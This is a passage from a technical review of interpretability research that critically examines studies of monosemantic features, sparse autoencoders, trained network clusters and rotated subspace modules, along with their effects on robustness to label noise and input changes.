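LoRA: y = Wx + ABx

MonoLoRA: y = Wx + σ(A σ(B σ(x)))

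Training on film reviews raised the average harm score of the model's answers from 4.83 to 7.90 with LoRA but lowered it to 3.53 with MonoLoRA. MonoLoRA also classified the reviews slightly better (94.84% against 92.78%). On a set of general instructions, the harm scores were almost the same, 6.12 and 6.04. The researchers measured how many values inside the update were zero, but not whether any of them had a single meaning. The outermost σ also stops the update from lowering any output of the layer, so MonoLoRA may preserve the model's behaviour simply because it can change less.

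None of these experiments used an adversarial attack, so they do not test whether removing overlap between features stops an attacker. Other studies suggest that sparsity may help against attacks whether or not features have single meanings. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compared ordinary principal components with sparse ones, which each use only a few inputs, and found that accuracy fell less under attack with the sparse components. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that inserting SAEs into language models weakened attacks designed for the unmodified models, especially when few features were active.

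### The toy model depends on the choice of units

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task is to decide whether x₁ is larger than x₂, but the embedding has only one dimension. A monosemantic embedding stores x₁, and a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂. They score each embedding by

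J = (distance between the class means) / (σ₀ × σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within the two classes. With clean labels, J is 6.2 for x₁ and 10.2 for x₁ − x₂. Wrong labels reduce both scores, but the score for x₁ falls more slowly and is higher once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

This crossover depends on the embedding's scale. Doubling every value of an embedding doubles the distance between the means but quadruples σ₀ × σ₁, so J halves even though the embedding holds the same information. Storing 2(x₁ − x₂) would reduce the polysemantic embedding's clean score to 5.1, below the score for x₁. Dividing the distance by the square root of σ₀ × σ₁ instead removes this dependence, and the polysemantic embedding then scores higher at every noise rate below 50%. The paper's similar argument about noisy inputs has the same problem.

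The polysemantic embedding also does better in a direct calculation. The sign of x₁ − x₂ always gives the correct answer, while the best rule based on x₁ alone is right 77% of the time. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't change the best rule for either embedding, so x₁ − x₂ remains better with enough training examples.

The simulation with 40 features and 20 dimensions is more useful because it measured accuracy instead of J. Superposition improved accuracy on clean data and reduced it when 90% of the labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy. But the simulation does not separate the effect of single meanings from the effects of other differences between the two embeddings.

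### Sparsity, dimensions and scale

Single meanings may not cause the gains in the frozen-encoder test. Randomly rotating the non-negative features before training the classifier would mix their meanings but, as with MonoCon and CCAR, need not change any predictions. With plain gradient descent, training would follow the same course apart from its random starting point, even on wrong labels, so the 48.1% would barely change. The gain must therefore come from distances and angles between embeddings, which both methods also alter.

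Sparsity may have made it harder for the classifier to fit wrong labels. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, show how much the classifier's settings matter. They trained linear classifiers on ordinary frozen features from 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, 40% of them with wrong labels. For one common network, accuracy rose from 61.4% with the default penalty on large weights to 78.6% with a penalty chosen on 1,000 correctly labelled images. This 17-point gain, made without changing the features, is larger than any in the frozen-encoder results above.

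Keeping only the leading principal components also raised accuracy, to 75.9%. Across the networks that Wang and Zhang tested, random projections to fewer dimensions gave about 40–75% of the gain from principal components. Part of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer directions in which to fit wrong labels. Keeping the leading components helped much less on CIFAR-100, adding only 4.6 points with 80% wrong labels, so reducing dimensions may not explain all of the monosemantic advantage on data with 100 classes.

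Zhang and colleagues kept the nominal number of dimensions at 2,048 for both the network's output and the SAE, but they did not match the effective dimension or report results for different classifier penalties. They showed that monosemantic features worked better than ordinary ones even with a loss designed for wrong labels. In an earlier comparison, Wang and colleagues penalized ordinary features to encourage sparsity, but only 0.03% of the values became zero, compared with 70% for non-negative features. They also used only clean labels, so their comparison can't show whether sparsity explains the robustness.

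Feature scale is another uncontrolled difference. If every feature value is half as large, each training step changes the classifier's weights half as much, and each change has half the effect on the scores. The classifier therefore learns about a quarter as fast. With training fixed at 50 epochs, training may end before the classifier has memorised the wrong labels. Rescaling all three kinds of feature to the same average length and tuning the penalty separately for each would test both explanations.

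*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) bears more directly on the claim about blocks. In it, classifiers that activate only some of their parts for each input withstood noise in the features better than classifiers that activate every part. The paper attributes this to features that fall into modules.

### SAE features as inputs to classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the largest later test, found no general advantage for SAE features. It compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. One group of classifiers was trained on SAE features of embeddings from the language model Gemma-2-9B, using the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. The other group used five standard methods on the embeddings themselves, each with tuned settings.

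For most tests, the researchers chose the best method on validation data and checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the choices improved the final result. On average, it did not, whether training examples were plentiful, scarce or unevenly divided between the classes. For data with wrong labels, they compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and again found no advantage. This conflicts with the 2024 image results, though these tasks had two classes instead of 100. The researchers also tuned the penalty for the classifier that used ordinary features, which the earlier study did not report doing.

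Weak baselines can easily make SAEs look better than they are. The win rate of SAE classifiers rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value across a text while the baselines used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text.

SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression when the kind of text changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.99. The AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its meaning was clear but narrower than its label suggested.

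Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found mixed results for images. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using embeddings from three networks with and without an SAE:

| Test images (accuracy, %) | DINOv2 | with SAE | CLIP | with SAE | ResNet | with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
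| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Artistic images | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve performance on new kinds of images, but SAE features did better in only five of the 12 comparisons on such images. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original embeddings, so a longer embedding alone does not explain the gains.

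SAE features also have trouble with new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that SAEs and linear probes failed on them in artificial data with superposition. Sparse coding, which searches for the best short list of features separately for each input, recovered the underlying factors.

### How stable SAE features are

If a small change to a text activates different features, anyone using those features to interpret the model gets a different explanation. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on three language models by changing one token at a time. When they replaced a word with a synonym, the sets of most active features before and after the change overlapped by 66–73%. These replacements never switched any of the individual features they tracked on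 or off.

Replacements chosen to cause damage had a much larger effect, reducing the overlap to roughly 20–30% and switching off about 90% of the features they were meant to switch off. Yet linear probes on the models' own embeddings still detected broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful, and the share of cases they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

This suggests that SAE features are more fragile than the embeddings they describe, but the comparison favours the probes, because the attacks targeted the SAEs. Many of the texts also had only 10 to 20 tokens, so changing one token could change the meaning a lot. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a training change that makes rare SAE features more likely to stay active when someone paraphrases a text.

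Larger dictionaries don't necessarily make features easier to interpret. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features to properties that people had labelled in images. They then changed one property at a time and checked whether the matching feature responded as expected. Larger dictionaries sometimes made this agreement worse.

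Features can also change when researchers retrain the SAE on the same data. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of features between runs of an SAE with 15 entries. However, it cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features matched for large SAEs.

These measures treat every feature separately. If replacing a word with a synonym swaps one active feature for a closely related one, the overlap falls as much as if an unrelated feature had appeared. Measuring the overlap between active groups of related features would show whether the groups are more stable than the individual features.

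## Networks trained to split into separate clusters

Engineers can also build blocks into a network's connections, so that each group of neurons passes signals mainly to a matching group in the next layer. Golechha and colleagues add a term to the training loss to produce these blocks, so that researchers can study one group at a time.

### Clusterability and its training loss

The method assigns every neuron in two adjacent layers to one of *k* clusters. Clusterability is the share of squared connection weight that stays inside clusters:

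C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same cluster) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer. In the following matrix, neurons 1 and 2 of each layer form one cluster, and neurons 3 and 4 form the other:

| From \ to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

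The squared weights inside the clusters add up to 18, and those of the two links between clusters add up to 2, so C = 18/20 = 0.9. Weights placed at random would give a C of about 1/*k*, which is 0.5 here.

Training minimises

cross-entropy − λC

with λ set to 20 or 40 (the paper gives both values). In the example, strengthening a crossing link of size 1 lowers C nine times as fast as strengthening an inside link of size 1 raises it. Training therefore acts mainly by weakening the crossing links. Golechha and colleagues assign neurons to equal clusters arbitrarily, because starting from a better grouping brought no lasting benefit.

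Clusterability doesn't account for how active the neurons are. Suppose neuron 3 in the example is ten times as active as neurons 1 and 2. It then contributes −10 to neuron 2 in the next layer, while neurons 1 and 2 contribute −1 and 2. Most of that neuron's input therefore comes from the other cluster, even though C is 0.9.

### Splitting ordinary and trained networks

To see how separable ordinary networks are, the researchers used spectral clustering, an algorithm that looks for groups of strongly linked neurons. For two clusters in a CIFAR-10 network, it reached a clusterability of only 0.6. They also tested Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two epochs of fine-tuning with the new loss:

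| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Scores can fall slightly below chance because the algorithm doesn't maximise C directly. The average over all equal divisions into four clusters is 0.25, so at least one division must score 0.25 or more. Ordinary networks may therefore be somewhat easier to split than the table suggests. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced an earlier version of the method, found that large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled networks. But a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies and still have many strong links between clusters. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) also searched for modules in small trained networks and only sometimes found meaningful ones.

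Training a network to split into clusters seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) while its clusterability rose to almost 1. For GPT2-small, an older language model, Golechha and colleagues raised the clusterability of each layer until performance began to drop. In most layers, the incoming weights could be separated further than the outgoing ones. The researchers report no overall loss of performance, but they haven't measured the trade-off on harder tasks or larger models.

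### Smaller circuits without more specialisation

The researchers trained a small image network with four clusters on CIFAR-10. They switched off all but one cluster to see whether it was sufficient to recognise a class, and switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for deer, and another for trucks. The network's accuracy was above 95% for every class. That figure is almost certainly for training images, because a network with a single convolutional layer can't come close to it on new photographs.

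In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Golechha and colleagues took these results as evidence of specialisation. In a revision that July, they concluded that clustered networks do not specialise more than ordinary ones, although their circuits are smaller. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), claimed that clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". Golechha withdrew it in July 2025 because some interpretations were incorrect and the techniques did not scale well.

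A circuit here is the part of the network needed to recognise one class. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly removing connections that don't contribute, and the measure of interpretability is the share of parameters left. The ordinary network's circuits were larger than the clustered network's for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, by 33% to 90%, with an average of 61%. On handwritten digits, they were about 38% larger on average.

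Sparsity could account for much of this difference. When four equal clusters are almost fully separate, about three quarters of the weights in a layer are close to zero, so the algorithm has fewer useful connections to keep. A fairer comparison would use an equally sparse network whose remaining connections form no clusters.

The GPT-2 experiment also fits the revised conclusion. The researchers took text samples that the model handled correctly and checked whether each of four clusters could handle them alone. About 30% of samples needed more than one cluster in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. According to the appendix, the researchers counted the clusters that failed alone on each sample. For many samples only one failed, so any of the other three was enough. The main text presents the results as evidence that most samples need only one or two clusters,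 but the clusters had largely duplicated each other's abilities. That duplication might protect the model if one cluster is damaged, but it doesn't give researchers a separate ability to study in each cluster.

### Is a smaller circuit easier to understand?

Golechha and colleagues did not test their circuits on people. According to *NeurCAM* (2024), an interpretable model should be modular, sparse and simulable. A model is modular if someone can understand a meaningful part of it by itself, sparse if it has few non-zero parameters, and simulable if a person can work through its whole decision in their head. Modularity and sparsity often help with simulation, but they don't guarantee it. The CIFAR-10 network has about 267,000 weights, so even a circuit with half a percent of them would have about 1,300, far too many for anyone to work through.

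Modular addition is a useful example because researchers already know how ordinary transformers solve it. The clustered transformer learned the same algorithm, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. The clusters reduce the number of connections an automated search must examine, but a person must still understand the same calculation.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that clusters make it easier to search for features with SAEs. The number of nearly orthogonal directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so several small clusters hold far fewer such directions than one large layer. But if the task still needs as many features, the network has to drop some, or the features inside each cluster will interfere with each other more.

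### Separate dictionaries for four domains

A researcher can also split the SAE used to interpret a network, rather than the network itself. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) took embeddings from the language model Mistral-7B for 200 short prompts about vision, language, links between senses, and reasoning. Luthra trained one SAE with 1,024 features on all the prompts and four SAEs with 256 features each, each on the 50 prompts from a different domain. The known domain labels were used to send each prompt to the right SAE.

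The main measure was how consistently prompts in the same domain activated the same features. For two prompts, this is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The average rose from 55.7% with the single SAE to 71.1% with the separate SAEs. It rose by 25.4 points for reasoning but only 3.8 for language.

Dictionary size may explain some or all of the increase. Luthra trained a single SAE with 256 features as a control but did not measure its overlap, so the main text's claim that the gain holds "even at matched capacity" is unsupported. On another measure, this smaller SAE concentrated its features more than the large one did, without any division into domains. Higher overlap is also not always better, because an SAE that activated the same features for every prompt would score 100% and reveal nothing about how prompts differ.

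The domains had few features of their own. In a shared dictionary, 6.2% of the most active features were exclusive to one domain, compared with 5.0% when Luthra assigned prompts to domains at random. The random results varied by about 1.0 point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The separate SAEs also rebuilt the embeddings slightly less accurately, with an error of 0.0031 instead of 0.0026.

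### Separate weights, activity and function

Neurons with few links to the rest of a network may still do the same job as other neurons. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two groups of 100 neurons, with each group receiving a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group therefore needed to send the other only whether its digit was odd or even.

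The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible links between the groups that the network could use. For this design, Newman's modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With a tenth of the links, Q is 0.41 out of a possible 0.5. Yet on two of three measures, the groups began to specialise in their own digits only when Q passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the links. If all links are equally strong, clusterability is Q + 0.5, so this threshold corresponds to 0.99. The two-cluster version of Pythia reached 0.98. The networks are too different to compare precisely, but these results suggest how clusters can have nearly separate weights without specialising.

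In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation also depends on the data and the size of the network. It was stronger when the two digits varied independently and when neurons or links were scarce. It was weaker when both groups saw both digits, because a group with enough neurons could then learn to recognise both.

Neurons with similar activity can also differ in function. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several ways to group neurons in small networks. Some methods grouped neurons that responded similarly to inputs, for example those with high covariance. Others grouped neurons with similar effects on the network's output or its loss. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar groupings, but the groupings from the two kinds had little in common.

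For example, two neurons may fall in the same block of a correlation matrix because both respond to round objects, even though one raises the score for "tomato" and the other the score for "ball". Conversely, a neuron for whiskers and a neuron for tails may respond to different photographs but both raise the score for "cat". A researcher therefore can't tell from a block in a heat map of correlations which ability would get worse if those neurons were switched off.

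Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, greatly increased modularity scores. Dropout probably does this by favoring networks in which several neurons can replace one another, and these near-copies form blocks. *Growing Brains*, by Liu, Khona and colleagues, describes networks whose neurons form groups by activity and task but not by connection strength, so separate functions don't require separate wiring.

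### Modules for combined image corruptions

Evidence that modules improve robustness comes from networks whose designers gave each module a specific job. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images of handwritten characters, everyday objects or faces. The images were either clean or had one of six changes, such as blur, noise or a 90-degree rotation. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six changes.

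The team compared three approaches. The first trained an ordinary classifier on all the single changes. The second added a contrastive loss to make each image's embedding invariant to the changes. The third trained a network on clean images, froze it, and added one module for each change. Each module learned to turn a changed image's embedding back into the clean image's embedding. For a blurred and rotated image, the network applied both the blur module and the rotation module.

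Training for invariance helped only slightly, and both approaches without modules rarely did better than chance on combinations of five or six changes. The modular network had the highest average accuracy in every group of combinations except pairs of changes to faces, where training for invariance was marginally better. On handwritten characters, networks whose embeddings were more similar across the single changes were not reliably more accurate on combinations.

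However, the modular network had a major advantage because Mason and colleagues gave it, but not the other networks, information about which changes each test image contained. Its results also varied much more between training runs, mainly because the best position for each module was hard to find. The main results come from the one of three runs that the researchers found most instructive, and in another run the modular network did much worse on faces. The researchers did not test adversarial attacks, and their modules were extra layers, not groups of correlated dimensions.

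Later work has tried to make modules more practical. *A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (2024) put a module in front of an existing classifier to adjust images before classification, which improved accuracy on mixed corruptions by 2.0 percentage points. *Instant Video Models* (2025) used modules that steady a network's features from one video frame to the next. Each module passes on a share of the new frame's features and fills in the rest from its previous output. Modules trained on different corruptions can be combined without further training. If one passes on 0.8 and the other 0.5, the combination passes on roughly 0.4, the product of the two.

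Other studies test how networks handle new combinations of content, rather than damage. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) argues that modular networks need far fewer examples when the task divides into parts. Its experiments include images made of several smaller pictures, with combinations of classes that never occurred in training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and found that fully disentangled networks needed 600% more parameters than ordinary ones. A new design that makes parts of the network invariant to particular attributes needed only 16% more parameters and improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. Invariance can therefore help when engineers build it into the structure.

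In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi measure modularity by function instead of weights. They replace activations inside a transformer and check how consistently it responds when one component of the input changes. A perfectly consistent network scores 1. They prove that, apart from statistical error, the additional loss of accuracy on new combinations is at most proportional to how far the network's score is from 1.

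## Modules that appear only after a rotation

The clusters that Golechha and colleagues trained are groups of neurons. A network can also separate two functions by using a different subspace of the embedding for each, even when every neuron contributes to both functions. Saha and colleagues searched for such modules and found them in several kinds of network whose neurons look unspecialised.

### Three levels of modularity

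The method multiplies an embedding *h* by a square matrix *Q* and cuts the result into three parts:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first part should hold the information needed for function A, and the second the information needed for function B. The third holds everything else, so that the search doesn't have to put unrelated information in the first two.

At the strictest level, *Q* may only reorder the dimensions. If that is enough to separate the functions, each function has its own neurons. At the next level, *Q* may rotate the embedding, which mixes the neurons. At the loosest level, *Q* may be any invertible matrix whose condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest) is within a limit, so it can also stretch and shear the space. Each level includes the one before it, because a reordering is a rotation (counting reflections as rotations) and a rotation is an invertible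 map.

A small example shows why a rotation may not be enough. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding stores a quantity *a* along the direction (1, 0) and a quantity *b* along (0.8, 0.6):

h = (a + 0.8b, 0.6b)

The network computes *b* as h₂/0.6 and *a* as h₁ − 1.33h₂. Setting h₁ to zero destroys the estimate of *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, but setting h₂ to zero destroys *b* and also changes the estimate of *a* to a + 0.8b. No rotation can fix this, because the directions used to compute *a* and *b* are not at right angles. An invertible map can make *a* and *b* the new coordinates, so that a researcher can remove either one without affecting the other.

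### Double dissociation

Neurologists use double dissociation to show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Some patients can't recognise faces but still recognise objects, and others have the opposite problem. The first group alone would be weak evidence for separate parts, because recognising faces might be harder, so that any damage would affect it first.

In a neural network, researchers can cause the damage themselves by setting one part of *Qh* to zero, mapping the result back with the inverse of *Q* and letting the network continue. This is called ablation. Saha and colleagues summarise the outcome in an index:

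DDI = (smaller intended drop in accuracy) − (larger unintended drop)

Negative values are set to zero. The index is high only if each ablation harms its own function much more than either one harms the other function.

One experiment used ten recurrent networks, which update their embedding step by step as input arrives. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that indicated which of the two to report. An invertible map produced these average results:

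| Part removed | Accuracy on motion (%) | Accuracy on colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| The rest | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so even a perfect separation that reduced each function to guessing would score only about 0.37. Removing the rest harmed both functions about equally, so the two modules also rely on something they share.

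Reordering and rotation both gave an index near zero, whether each part had two dimensions or 50. Linear regression found one direction that accounted for 77% of the variance in the motion evidence and another for 76% of the variance in the colour evidence, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So a network can carry information along a direction without depending on that direction, which is a reason not to infer function from a linear probe alone.

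### Networks trained on eleven tasks

The main experiment compared recurrent networks that used softplus with ones that used tanh as their activation function, the non-linear step that turns a neuron's input into its output. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is always positive, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1. Each network had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks with no computation in common: pointing in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

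In the softplus network, the activity of 74% of neurons varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. In the tanh network, only 30% of neurons were this specialised. The index for the two tasks was:

| Method of separation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, chosen by their variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better reordering of the tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The separation in that network therefore exists mainly in mixtures of neurons. It is also less complete than in the softplus network. A damaged network that pointed in a random direction would be right about 20% of the time, so the highest index should be about 0.8.

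The invertible map did slightly worse than the rotation in the softplus network, even though invertible maps include all rotations. The search for *Q* can miss the best solution. Saha and colleagues also kept the version of each map with the largest intended drops, and the values for invertible maps are the best across the part sizes and stretch limits they tried. They calculated the index on new trials, but choosing the best setting still makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

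Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) predicted this result in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each period of each task, such as the memory period. In networks with non-negative activity, groups of neurons served groups of periods with similar computations. Silencing one of these groups damaged only the tasks that required a delayed response. Tanh networks had no such clear groups. But when Driscoll and colleagues correlated task periods rather than neurons, they found similar blocks in both kinds of network. They concluded that the tanh networks had clusters that did not line up with single neurons. The ablations by Saha and colleagues add causal evidence for this.

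### Content and style, syntax and meaning

In image networks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate content, such as the objects in a scene and their layout, from artistic style. They redrew 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings and used the resulting 640,000 images to train *Q*. They trained it to place versions of the same scene close together in the content part and scenes in the same style close together in the style part.

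The test used 100 new scenes in 100 new styles and no ablation. For each image, the researchers found the 99 nearest neighbours in each part and counted how many shared its style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the style part held 1.1 times as many style matches as the content part after reordering, 7.2 times as many after a rotation, and 16.1 times as many after an invertible map. The corresponding ratios for content matches were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other image networks followed the same pattern, but in ResNets, the family that MonoCon and CCAR use, the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with an invertible map.

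The language experiment separated syntax from meaning. For each of 627 sentences, a language model wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. Saha and colleagues then compared how often each part of the embedding led to the right kind of match. A score of 0 means that the intended part did no better than the other, and 1 means that only the intended part ever succeeded. These are the scores for the single nearest neighbour:

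| Model | Property | Reordering | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-410M | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The syntax scores may partly reflect shared small words. In the printed examples, such as "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing", every sentence with the same structure also contains "through", "their" and "when". The embedding is an average over all the tokens in a sentence, so part of it could match sentences correctly by detecting these words, without representing grammar. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases also tend to share words.

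Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation because it shows what a researcher can extract from an embedding, not what the network uses. The invertible map may also stretch some directions far more than others. In some of the image experiments, the largest stretch was about 10,000 times the smallest, so a nearest-neighbour search could pick up differences too small to affect the network. Saha and colleagues propose settling this by removing the content part and checking whether the network can no longer recognise objects but can still judge texture.

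Two other tests give some support to the split. On images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the content part was better for matching shapes. In brain recordings, the style part better predicted activity in early visual areas, while the content part better predicted activity in later areas that respond to objects.

### Can a flexible map manufacture modules?

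With enough freedom, a map can find structure that has nothing to do with how a network works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one test, they perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task the models could not perform. Using only linear maps avoids this problem, but a linear map on 256 dimensions still has 65,536 adjustable numbers.

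Saha and colleagues therefore ran two controls on the ten motion and colour networks. First, they replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by exactly the same amounts but in different directions. Second, they shuffled the motion and colour targets and searched for new maps, five times per network:

| Map | Mean index |
|---|---|
| Learned with the true targets | 0.261 |
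| Learned with shuffled targets | 0.010 |
| Random, with the same stretches | 0.0009 |

No control map scored as high on the index as the learned map for the same network. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base also reduced all the selectivity ratios to about 1. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce the separation.

The method also failed to separate tasks that share most of their computation, as it should. In the networks with 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the comparison of two stimuli from a version with a delay between them, and from a version in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli. The index never exceeded 0.052 with softplus or 0.002 with tanh. With images of handwritten digits, the method separated content from style but could not separate the exact content of an image from the digit it showed, which was inevitable because the exact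 content determines the digit. The failures on related tasks are more informative because they show that the search does not split every pair of tasks a network can perform.

These controls leave open whether a network has more than one set of modules. The researchers choose two functions in advance and look for a map that separates them, so another pair could divide the same embedding differently.

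### When single neurons become modular

Why do modules line up with neurons in some networks but not in others? Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, answer this question exactly for a simple linear autoencoder. It must rebuild a set of factors *s* perfectly from neurons *z*, whose activity can't be negative. Among all the solutions, the theory looks for the one that minimises

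mean of ‖z‖² + λ × (sum of all squared weights)

This quantity stands for energy use and resembles the penalties that engineers apply to ordinary networks. A solution is modular if each neuron depends on only one factor.

Take two factors, s₁ and s₂, that each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A modular code uses the neurons

s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1

where the added constants keep the activity from falling below zero. A mixed code rotates the factors by 45 degrees first:

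(s₁ + s₂)/√2 + c and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + c

The penalty on the weights is the same in both codes. The mean squared activity of a neuron is its variance plus the square of its constant, and a rotation doesn't change the total variance, so the code with the smaller constants has the lower total penalty. Each constant depends only on how low the neuron's activity would go without it.

If the data include the corner where both factors are −1, the sum (s₁ + s₂)/√2 falls to −1.41, and *c* must be at least 1.41. If the factors never take extreme values together, *c* can be smaller. Consider three data sets, each with four possible points:

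| Possible values of (s₁, s₂) | Correlation | Energy, modular | Energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners, equally common | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| All four corners, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) four times as common as the others | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally common | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the second data set, the factors are strongly correlated, but mixing them isn't worthwhile. In the third, they are uncorrelated, yet mixing reduces the energy by a third because the corners of their joint range are missing. The joint range of the factors therefore matters more than their statistical independence.

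For two factors with their means subtracted, the general condition is that every mixture with non-zero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

(min of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ × min s₁)² + (w₂ × min s₂)²

Here each factor has the sign that puts its lowest value no further from the mean than its highest. If the condition holds for every mixture, the best code is modular, and if any mixture violates it, at least some neurons will mix factors. In the third data set, equal weights of 1 give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. Correlation appears in the formula, but if every extreme corner occurs in the data, the best code is modular whatever the correlation. Having every extreme corner is close to the factorised support that Roth and colleagues reward in training. The result also applies to factors that need several dimensions, such as an angle stored as a sine and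 a cosine, and each of those factors then gets its own group of neurons.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in non-linear networks. One network received a nine-by-nine image with a single bright pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With non-negative activity and an energy penalty, separate neurons represented the two answers, but without these constraints the neurons mixed them. With the constraints in place, removing combinations of answers from one corner of the range caused much more mixing than adding correlations that made the answers just as dependent on each other. Removing a single corner point did not cause mixing.

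Real networks also tolerate some reconstruction error, whereas the theory assumes none. In one simulation, a corner occurred only 1% of the time. The neurons stayed modular when errors were heavily penalized, but with a lighter penalty they mixed the factors, as if the corner never occurred. A possible but very rare combination in ordinary training data may therefore have no effect.

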